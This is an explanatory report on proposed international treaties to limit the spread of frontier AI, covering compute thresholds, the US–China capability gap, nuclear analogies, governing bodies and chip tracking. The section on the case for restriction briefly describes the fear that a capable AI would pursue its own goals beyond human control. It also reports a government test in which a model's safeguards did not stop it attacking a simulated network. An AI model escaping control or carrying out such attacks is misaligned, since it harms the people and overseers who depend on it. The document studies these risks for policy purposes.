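# Treaties to restrict the spread of frontier AI: design, enforcement and who is excluded

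## What an AI non-proliferation treaty would restrict, and why

An AI non-proliferation treaty is a proposed agreement among states to stop the most capable AI systems, and the means of making them, from spreading to countries or groups that lack them. Several proposals centre on the United States and China, the two leading developers. No such treaty exists as of December 2026, though governments have signed narrower AI agreements that contain some of the same elements. Researchers have published detailed designs, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete set of treaty articles. Most designs borrow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, and they raise the same long-running dispute about whether it is fair to allow some states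 a technology that others are denied.

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Because that line moves every few months, treaty drafters look for a measurable criterion. They usually choose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, ten thousand times as much as GPT-2 (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, but Belfield defends its use on the practical grounds that developers often learn a model's abilities only after training it, when someone may already have stolen it.

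### What can spread

A country that wants frontier AI can build its own or get hold of someone else's.

Building a frontier model takes AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run large models. Analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. A state that cannot buy chips can try to make them, but it needs chipmaking machines, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Its developers can also rent chips in another country and train a model on them over the internet, without any hardware crossing a border. Building a model also takes research knowledge, meaning the methods that turn chips and data into a capable model, and much of that travels with skilled people when they change jobs. Scher and colleagues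 think only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide could contribute to the research they want to restrict.

Acquiring someone else's AI system means getting its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Spies can steal weights, but theft is often unnecessary because some developers publish theirs as open-weight models that anyone can download. A developer can also copy some of a stronger model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. An ordinary customer account can be enough to collect those outputs.

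Several of these routes already run from the United States to China. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling from Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, list espionage, returning staff and the purchase of ready-made training environments as other routes.

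### Who leads, and by how much

In early December 2026 three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, held all of the top ten places on the index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). In January the gap was 4 points. It widened partly because the firm made its test harder, giving more weight to unpublished questions and to complex tasks that a model must carry out on its own. But American models also improved faster. In little more than a month the best American score rose 7 points, while the best Chinese score rose 1.

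Index points mean little to a negotiator, who wants to know how much time a lead is worth. Epoch AI converts one into the other. Its Capabilities Index fits a single statistical model to many benchmarks at once, giving each AI model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, so that the expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

Epoch AI places models and benchmarks on one scale, where a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. It can then look up when an American model first reached the level that a Chinese model has now. By that method, Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own benchmarks in April 2026 and found a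 lag of about eight months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) also assumes a seven-month American lead, but it takes that figure from Epoch AI, so it should not count as independent evidence.

Estimates of how far Chinese models lag American ones depend heavily on the test. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models at some coding tasks. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated its lag as under two months on Artificial Analysis's index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's. The gap looks smaller in percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and by October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. But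 scores on many benchmarks cluster near the maximum, where a difference of a few percent can represent months of work. By late November discussion had shifted to Chinese models falling as much as nine months behind, as in Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026). Six to nine months is a fair estimate for public models at the end of 2026, but it excludes whatever American companies have built and not released.

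All of these figures describe past gaps. A treaty drafter also needs to estimate how long a follower will take to reach today's frontier, which can be longer. Extrapolating from trend lines, Scaling01 projects that Chinese models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, in March 2027, 11 months later. Tilmanr and Schaeffer object that neither number shows how the gap would change if American companies slowed down, which is the question that matters for policy. Some of China's capability comes from American chips and models, so China would gain less from them if they stopped improving or became unavailable.

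There is much less evidence on how far the next country after China trails the frontier. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it would catch up in "a couple of years", relying on Artificial Analysis's comparison of countries. Epoch AI's index is consistent with a lag of about that length or a much shorter one. Mistral Medium 3, a French model released in May 2025, scored about 135, close to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the previous October, which would put France seven months behind. But the error band on that score extends down to 125, roughly GPT-4's level in March 2023, which would mean a lag of 26 months. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), officials told reporters in June 2026 that Japanese as well as Chinese models had narrowed the gap faster than intelligence agencies expected.

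Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, which leaves 18% for all other countries. Germany, Japan and France once led in scientific supercomputing, but they had marginal shares of large AI clusters in Epoch AI's May 2025 count. These are middle powers, states with real wealth, talent or industry that do not lead in frontier AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* points out that no coalition of middle powers could approach the more than $700 billion that five American companies expected to spend on capital projects in 2026.

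### The nuclear bargain

The model for most proposals is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. They keep their weapons and promise to pursue negotiations on disarmament. Every other member permanently renounces nuclear weapons and in return gains access to civilian nuclear technology.

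The same industry produces reactor fuel and bomb material, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members without nuclear weapons keep their promise. These members declare their nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they find on site to see whether any is missing. Finke calls this degree of voluntary submission to an international body unprecedented and attributes it to how much governments feared nuclear war.

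India, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common rules for what they will sell and on what conditions. The group is not a treaty, and each government enforces the rules through its own law. Together, the treaty and the group have held the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. Israel and Pakistan also stayed out of the treaty and built weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

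### Two kinds of treaty, and export controls

The NPT is a two-tier treaty in which leading states keep capabilities that the other members agree not to acquire. An AI version might let the United States and China keep training models of any size, while Brazil, Germany and South Korea promised to stay below a set amount of training compute in exchange for chips and access to the leaders' models. Belfield's proposals come close to this. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Any country willing to meet this condition would qualify. But Belfield also proposes a joint project, led by the United States with its allies, to carry out the frontier training runs, which would create a second tier.

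A common-limit treaty sets the same ceiling for every member, including the leaders in AI, and restricts exports to non-members. The clearest example is the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California. No member could train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller training runs would be unrestricted. The ceiling is low, at about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. Members would also stop exporting AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out.

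Although the ceiling would apply to every country, it would still preserve some of the current leaders' advantage. The draft bans new training above the ceiling but lets people keep using existing models, so countries that trained large models before the treaty would keep them and latecomers could not train equivalents.

Both kinds of treaty differ from an export control, which is a national rule that requires permission to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that sorted every country into classes for the purchase of AI chips and, for the first time, covered model weights, as Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing policy, explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. It withdrew the rule four months later. The countries in those classes had not agreed to the rule, had no say in their classification and owed no inspections beyond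 those a particular licence required. The rule also did not limit what American companies could build at home. A treaty would turn some of those one-sided restrictions into promises that other states had accepted and could hold the United States to.

### Where AI is unlike uranium

The nuclear comparison works well for chips, whose supply is perhaps even easier to restrict than that of nuclear goods. Belfield counts 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each item the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, but one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A step that so few firms or states control is called a chokepoint, because they can deny others access to it.

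Nuclear-style material accounting works badly for model weights. IAEA inspectors can track uranium because a kilogram that is moved elsewhere is missing from where it was. A thief who copies a set of weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory will not reveal the theft. No one can recall a model once its weights are published. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, so a treaty that covered only closed models would protect a short lead.

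Civilian and military uses are also much harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to about 5%, and weapons need around 90%, which gives inspectors something to measure. The same AI model can find a flaw in a bank's software for the bank to repair or for a criminal to exploit. An AI treaty therefore has no clean equivalent to the NPT's offer of the peaceful uses without the weapon.

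Governments built the first nuclear bombs, but private companies build frontier AI and sell it to the public. Five American companies held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A government that signed a treaty would be promising to restrain companies whose investors expect growth.

Finally, the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, whereas physics fixes the amount of material needed for a bomb. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of a threefold drop each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take under 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three years, so a fixed compute ceiling would allow increasingly capable models.

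### The case for restriction, and the reply

Supporters offer three main reasons, and they do not all lead to the same treaty.

Misuse is the easiest reason to document. The more people who have a capable model, the more likely it is that one of them will use it for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a job that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, and the best American models succeeded six or seven times in ten. But Moonshot AI was about to publish Kimi K3's weights, and anyone who downloads a model can run it outside the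 developer's control. The risk of misuse supports a two-tier treaty reasonably well, provided those allowed to keep capable models can be trusted.

The fear about loss of control is that a sufficiently capable system would pursue its own goals and people could not stop it. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. If they are right, it hardly matters which laboratory builds the system, and a treaty that exempts the leaders in AI would fail to restrict the most likely source of such an accident.

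According to the racing argument, developers who would prefer to go slowly cannot, because a rival would overtake them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would have about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last until the next country caught up. On this view, the leaders need limits on everyone else before they can accept limits on themselves.

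The main objection is that fewer holders means more concentrated power. A state or company that alone controls the strongest AI may gain an economic and military advantage that nobody can later undo, and a treaty would legally protect that advantage. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, since it could leave superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in every field, under the control of perhaps one to ten people. That answer is reasonable for their own draft, which bars everyone from building such a system, but it doesn't support a two-tier treaty, which would deliberately keep the number of holders small and depend on their good behaviour.

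## Who writes the rules and who may join

The danger of letting only a few actors control frontier AI depends partly on who runs the treaty and whether they have to obey it. The published designs range from a club of American allies to a treaty open to every state.

### The governing bodies

Belfield proposes building on the network of AI safety institutes, the state bodies that test advanced models, which ten countries and the European Union agreed to form in 2024. The network would grow into an International AI Agency, which would write safety standards, inspect developers and data centres, and help members gain access to AI. Its findings would determine which countries could import chips under the Secure Chips Agreement, and a country that failed could fix its rules and apply again. The United States would accept the same standards and audits as other countries, but its models would face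 no size limit.

Belfield expects the agency to start without China because of hostility between China and the US, Chinese objections to American export controls, and Western fear of espionage. The US would dominate the joint training project that Belfield proposes alongside the agreement. Belfield considers requiring unanimous decisions, giving each state one vote, and weighting votes by financial contribution, as the International Monetary Fund does. But Belfield thinks the US would more likely make the decisions itself and consult its partners, who could object and ultimately leave.

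In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council would initially have two members, the United States and China. The council would set policy and the budget, appoint a Director-General, and approve challenge inspections (visits to sites where someone suspects cheating). A technical body would do the daily work. The council could act only if both members agreed, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. Taken alone, the article on the council would let either country block an inspection of its own facilities, but the draft also protects the intelligence-gathering that each would use to watch the other.

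Any state could join the wider coalition, but the council would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly. Scher and colleagues would consider adding states to the council if they had significant power or special leverage over AI. Since the council acts by consensus, either of its two founders could presumably keep a third country out. An ordinary member would accept the same training ceiling as the founders, limits on AI research, and monitoring of all but small groups of chips. The council could later change those terms without that member's vote. The member would also promise to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable measures against countries developing superintelligence outside the treaty.

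*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes something closer to an ordinary United Nations treaty. Any state could sign, and the leading powers would have no special seats. Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, and would negotiate the creation of an agency that could later adjust or lift it. They would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto action.

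This draft would require much more of the leading states than the one by Scher and colleagues. It bans developing, possessing or using models above the cap, and it covers armed forces. The proposed cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have outlawed GPT-4, which had been on the market for eight months when the draft appeared. Of these treaties, it is the most equal on paper, and the leading states have the least reason to sign it.

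*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and offers a "conditional" treaty of its own. Developers training models above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of the model, its security and the company's management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. American and Chinese companies would face no fixed ceiling, but foreign officials would have a say over their work. The network would favour countries that can staff a competent institute. The paper lists the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but not China, as having one by early 2025.

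The network's power to stop a model would depend heavily on who carries the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues describe two views. In one, governments need convincing evidence that a model is dangerous before they intervene. In the other, held by Miotti and Wasil, developers must supply evidence that it is safe. The British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe, so the network could stop almost anything if the burden fell on developers, but might stop very little if it fell on the auditors.

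### What great powers have accepted before

The political scientists Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, compare general types of regime by their precedents. Their "NPT+" regime combines non-proliferation with agreed norms for how states that have the technology use it. They think it is the only multilateral arrangement for powerful military technology with a strong historical precedent. It also places the fewest demands on the leading states, which may keep developing the technology that other states give up.

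Under verified limits, either states or an international body would enforce restrictions on AI development in every country. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They add that IAEA inspections fall mainly on regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted anything as intrusive. Inspections are even harder to accept for AI with military uses, because a cyber weapon, unlike an artillery shell, loses most of its value once the other side knows what it is.

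*Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites a 1987 agreement that opened American and Soviet missile sites to inspectors from the other side. The treaty shows that rivals can tolerate inspectors, but it banned only ground-launched missiles of certain ranges, and both sides kept missiles on submarines and aircraft. A country that gave up frontier AI would have no similar substitute.

An international monopoly would place all frontier development in one organisation. Scholefield and colleagues describe several plans in which only a joint international laboratory could train models above a given size. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than verified limits but might weaken national sovereignty. The United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear energy in 1946, the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international authority control of all dangerous nuclear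 work. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were running.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too early to say which regime is most feasible. They also list hegemony, an outcome in which one actor gets far enough ahead to control the technology alone, without needing a treaty.

| Design | Who decides | Who can join | What a joiner accepts | Do the leaders bind themselves? |
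|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip-exporting states, guided by an international agency's findings | Any state with certified AI regulation; China probably absent at first | Safety standards, audits and chip tracking | To the standards, with no ceiling |
| US–China council | The United States and China, by consensus | Any state as a member; few on the council | Training ceiling, research limits, chip monitoring, cooperation against outside projects | Yes, but they keep existing models and control the rules |
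| Global compute cap | A yearly conference of members, later an agency | Any state | A ban on developing, holding or using models above the cap | Yes, including their armed forces |
| Conditional treaty | A network of AI safety institutes | States, working through such institutes | Audits above a compute threshold, and possible pauses | To audits and pauses, with no fixed ceiling |
| NPT+ | States, through shared rules | Holders and non-holders, on different terms | Non-holders give up the technology | Only in how they use it |
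| Verified limits | States or an international body | All states, ideally | Limits on development and intrusive monitoring | Yes |
| International monopoly | The organisation that holds the technology | Depends on its charter | No independent frontier development | Yes, by handing over their programmes |

### Would nearly everyone join?

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition that includes the United States and China to attract nearly all other states, even reluctant ones. The two countries could offer security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose economic sanctions if needed. The NPT gives this some support, since it has 191 members. But France and China, which both had nuclear weapons, stayed out until 1992, 24 years after the treaty opened for signature.

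Even near-universal membership might not be enough. The world has lived with a handful of nuclear states outside the NPT, but Scher and colleagues compare a single superintelligence built outside their treaty to a mass nuclear exchange. They therefore pair the offer of membership with plans to suppress development elsewhere.

Their prediction assumes that the United States and China would jointly press other countries for many years while remaining rivals on most other matters. It also assumes that other governments would come to fear superintelligence as they learned more about it. A government unconvinced by the same evidence would see two powers asking it to accept permanent inspection. The threat of exclusion also works only if countries outside the treaty cannot get chips, which the two founders cannot ensure alone.

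A treaty to keep AI chips from non-member states would need the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield names these four and the United States, but not China, as the places where the key companies in the chip supply chain are concentrated. The Dutch government could let ASML sell or service machines in non-member states, and Taiwan could let TSMC go on making chips for them. Japan could keep exporting chipmaking equipment and materials to them, and South Korea could keep exporting the specialised memory that AI chips need.

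Belfield writes that these governments cooperate with American chip controls today because they share a concern about China's capabilities and value their alliances with the United States. A treaty run jointly with China would weaken the first motive and might strain the alliances. Taiwan would be enforcing rules that Beijing had helped to write and could veto. It would also struggle to sign, since most governments do not recognise it as a state and China would object to any treaty that recognised it as one. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory", and an AI treaty would need a similar arrangement.

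Belfield considers what might happen if the United States shut its allies out of its own AI project. The allies could pool Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Belfield doubts that the East Asian governments would join, because they rely on the United States for defence, and British or French protection would be a poor replacement. The same dependence would make it risky for them to openly refuse a US–China treaty.

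Half-hearted enforcement is easier and may do nearly as much damage. China's new lithography machines are not yet ready for production, but Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, argues that continued servicing by American and allied companies is speeding their progress. If allied governments leave such gaps while trying to hold China back, they might well leave larger ones when enforcing a treaty they had no part in writing. It would be sensible to offer the four allies council seats. They meet Scher and colleagues' criterion of special leverage over AI better than almost anyone, though each new member would add another veto.

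### Why the second power might decline

An equal limit favors the parties that are already ahead. If the United States and China stopped training larger models at the end of 2026, American companies would keep the better ones. They would also keep far more chips. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the ratio of American to Chinese compute between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. China would give up its chance to catch up and would need American consent to lift the limits later.

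One remedy would be to let China catch up in compute before the limits took effect. This is the concession most likely to attract China, but the United States would resist it because it would make the treaty harder to enforce. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that can each break an agreement by advancing in secret, and finds that the agreement holds only while each still has time to respond to the other's breach. In its example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen frontier, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

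The same model helps explain why two countries may never reach a deal that would benefit both. Each is better off if both hold back than if both race. But if each expects the other to keep racing, racing is the sensible choice for both, and nothing in the model automatically moves them to the better outcome.

Beijing also has reasons to doubt American motives. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, the party-run Global Times published Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026). The Chinese experts in the article saw American supporters and opponents of a slowdown as sharing the aim of containing China and preserving American dominance. The newspaper is hardly neutral, but there was recent evidence for this view. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just said it was important to stay ahead of China.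 According to *Who Can Say No?*, Amodei accepts that a perceived need to keep a lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down, and he calls the more ambitious forms of global agreement unlikely.

Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an opinion column, recounts a conversation in Beijing in which the columnist cited US–Soviet nuclear coordination as a precedent. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the Chinese counterpart replied. This is one anecdote, but it identifies a real difficulty with the nuclear analogy, which puts China in the position of a country that no longer exists.

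China also has less need to join another government's forum as a junior member if it can shape rules in its own. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that the July 2026 World AI Conference recorded an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

Others question whether China is racing for superintelligence at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States constructed and promoted almost all of that narrative. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow". On this reading, Beijing expects to need about ten years to match American chip production, accepts somewhat weaker models in the meantime, and aims to win by applying AI in factories and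 infrastructure. This is an outsider's account of Chinese plans, but if it is right, Beijing might tolerate second place for a decade but refuse to commit to it permanently. The length of the treaty would then matter more than how far behind China was when it began.

### Trading throttling for a slowdown

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not agree to slow its AI development on terms that leave it permanently in second place, so the United States should seek a mutual deal and be ready to threaten throttling to get one.

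The argument is that China will sign if it expects to do better under the treaty than without it. Mutual limits make signing more attractive, and a credible threat to restrict what China needs for AI makes refusing less attractive. The threat has to be conditional, because signing would bring China no relief if Washington meant to keep the restrictions in place regardless. Restrictions are therefore most useful to the United States as a concession it can offer in return for China's signature.

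Chips are the obvious thing to restrict, and some can now be sold legally to China. In January 2026 the US government began deciding case by case whether to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips to eligible Chinese customers, instead of presuming it would refuse them. AI Frontiers estimates that the rule could allow as many as 2 million H200 sales. Selling chips gives the US government something to withhold later, but it cannot take back chips already delivered. Each one adds to China's compute and so shortens the time China would need to catch up during a pause.

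The threat may also be weaker than it appears. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argued that China did not want the chips on offer, and that American fear of a trade disruption was giving Beijing leverage. China can also restrict supplies, as it did in 2025 with exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need.

Imposing export controls can weaken the threat of further ones. According to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, the controls that Washington imposed in October 2022 greatly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance. Another round would give Chinese companies and officials more reason to buy domestic chips, even inferior ones, which would leave Washington with less trade to restrict the next time.

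Beijing would also have to believe that the United States would carry out the threat. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group finds that American technology controls are caught between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, and considers a middle path most likely. If the United States sells chips one year and threatens to stop the next, Beijing may wait for the policy to change.

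Some doubt whether Washington needs the threat at all. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who think China would win if America slowed down misread Beijing's capabilities. If so, the United States could slow somewhat without a treaty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that restraint can serve America's own interest by helping to avoid a preventive war. A rival that expected American AI to leave it defenceless might attack before that happened. Throttling could increase that fear, particularly if Beijing took it as preparation for dominance.

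Goldstein and Salib's premise is more convincing than their remedy, because no Chinese government seems likely to promise to remain second forever. Throttling might still help bring China into negotiations, but only alongside terms that offered it a way out of second place, and probably only while it still depended on foreign chips and machines.

### Regulators who answer to the party

Even a willing Chinese government could not easily create the kind of independent regulator that some plans require. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and three co-authors, calls for national AI regulators with enough independence from politicians to shut down training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies. In China, regulators answer to the Communist Party. In 2020, Chinese regulators cleared the financial company Ant Group to sell shares, then halted the sale at the last minute after its founder,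 Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulation. Such a regulator can be very forceful, but it cannot resist the leadership if it decides to break a treaty.

Local officials may protect companies from enforcement because their careers often depend on growth and investment. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. Enforcement improved when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A province that had attracted a leading AI company might shield it in the same way.

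A treaty could require regulators to be competent and open instead of independent. China's civil nuclear industry is a model for this, because its regulators sit inside party-led ministries, yet the IAEA works with them and inspects some civilian plants. Party control could even help enforcement if the leadership wanted the treaty to work, since the party has committees inside many technology companies.

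Proposals differ on what an international agency should inspect. Belfield's agency would monitor individual companies and data centres. Under a rival proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues, the agency would certify whole jurisdictions, as international bodies do in aviation and shipping. Certification is less intrusive, which might appeal to Beijing, but it relies heavily on the national regulator's honesty. Direct inspection would be safer in China's case, but the United States could hardly demand it without accepting the same. Washington may not be ready for a strong regulator either. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, said that AI companies could regulate themselves.

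## Controlling chips and the machines that make them

Most treaty designs have inspectors count AI chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced chips as governments treat enriched uranium, so that officials reliably know where the chips are.

### From lithography machine to data centre

Chipmaking starts with a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Factories can print fairly fine patterns with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines by exposing each layer several times, but this costs more and ruins more chips. ASML also leads the DUV market, with Nikon of Japan a distant second.

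Nvidia designs most AI chips. Google and Amazon design their own and are increasing production, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). Designers use software mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, then send their designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to order. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculating. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought only two or three plants ran the manufacturing process used for most AI chips.

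A processor working on a large model also has to fetch huge amounts of data quickly, so each AI chip carries stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Only three companies produce it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. SK Hynix had more than half the market in 2025. A packaging plant then joins the memory and the processor on a single base. TSMC dominates this step as well, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds no alternative with comparable scale or yield.

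After packaging, Dell, Supermicro, Lenovo and many smaller firms build the chips into servers, resellers trade them, and thousands of data centres install them. Under a treaty, the best chance to record every chip would therefore come before it left the packaging plant. The United States has already brought several of the governments concerned into Pax Silica, a supply-chain partnership, but a treaty would require much more of them.

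### How a treaty would use the chain

The draft by Scher and colleagues would have inspectors start at the plants that make processors and memory, and follow each chip through testing, packaging and assembly to its installation at a declared site. If inspectors could not track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until they could. Other chipmaking would mostly continue, because an AI chip's large memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices let inspectors distinguish it from a phone chip. There is a precedent in the 1987 US–Soviet missile treaty, which let inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants for 13 years, weighing and sometimes x-raying any vehicle big enough to carry a missile.

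Members could sell AI chips to each other fairly easily. The seller would give 14 days' notice, the treaty's technical body would normally approve the sale, and inspectors could watch the transfer. The rules for chipmaking machines would be stricter, because a chip factory can keep producing for many years, while a chip is useful for only a few. A country might join the treaty, build its own supply chain and then leave. Each sale of machines would therefore need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, which would consider how likely the buyer was to divert them or withdraw from the treaty. The council could also cap yearly chip production to prevent members from stockpiling chips before leaving.

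The clause on machines covers transfers within a country as well as between countries. Read literally, it would require a TSMC plant in Arizona to get Beijing's consent before buying American chipmaking equipment. Neither government is likely to accept that without changes. Most designers have avoided the problem by leaving machines out. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six would track chip production but only two would restrict equipment exports.

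Under the draft, any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to go to a monitored site once sold. Each member would submit a register of these chips, giving their location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Because broken chips might be repaired, they would stay on the register until officials certified their destruction. Checking what the chips are doing once installed is harder.

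Belfield would build the Secure Chips Agreement in stages from existing export controls, starting with a registry that tracks every advanced AI chip from factory to destruction. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start the registry. The next stage is a chain of custody, in which the last recorded holder is responsible if a chip disappears. Auditors could check a random sample instead of every chip, because anyone planning a frontier training run would have to divert many. If 1% of the registered chips were missing, a random audit of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one gap.

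Later chips would carry security features of their own, including a location check that relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. If the reply takes *t* seconds and light travels at speed *c*, the chip can be no farther away than

$$d=\frac{ct}{2}$$

A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion could also have delayed it. Belfield also suggests chips that stop working unless another party keeps renewing their licence. Members would not refuse chips to countries without certified AI regulation until the final stage. *Chips for Peace*, a framework published by the legal research institute LawAI, relies on the same threat of exclusion but pairs it with a promise to share the benefits of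 AI with countries that would otherwise miss out.

Scher and colleagues, drawing on an earlier engineering assessment, expect that hardware features able to withstand covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require location checks on exported chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft bill did not settle how to verify a chip's location if someone broke into its secure area, or what to do about users who faked its signals.

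### Finding the chips that already exist

A registry of new chips would miss the roughly 20.2 million AI chips that companies have already made. Scher and colleagues argue that these would still matter even as new chips outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many chips escape monitoring, whatever their share of the total. A thousand H100s are about 0.005% of the world's stock, and they could train a model up to the draft's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 12 days. Voluntary declarations would not help much, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Inspectors could not rely on checking old chips remotely either, since an owner could refuse to install the necessary software.

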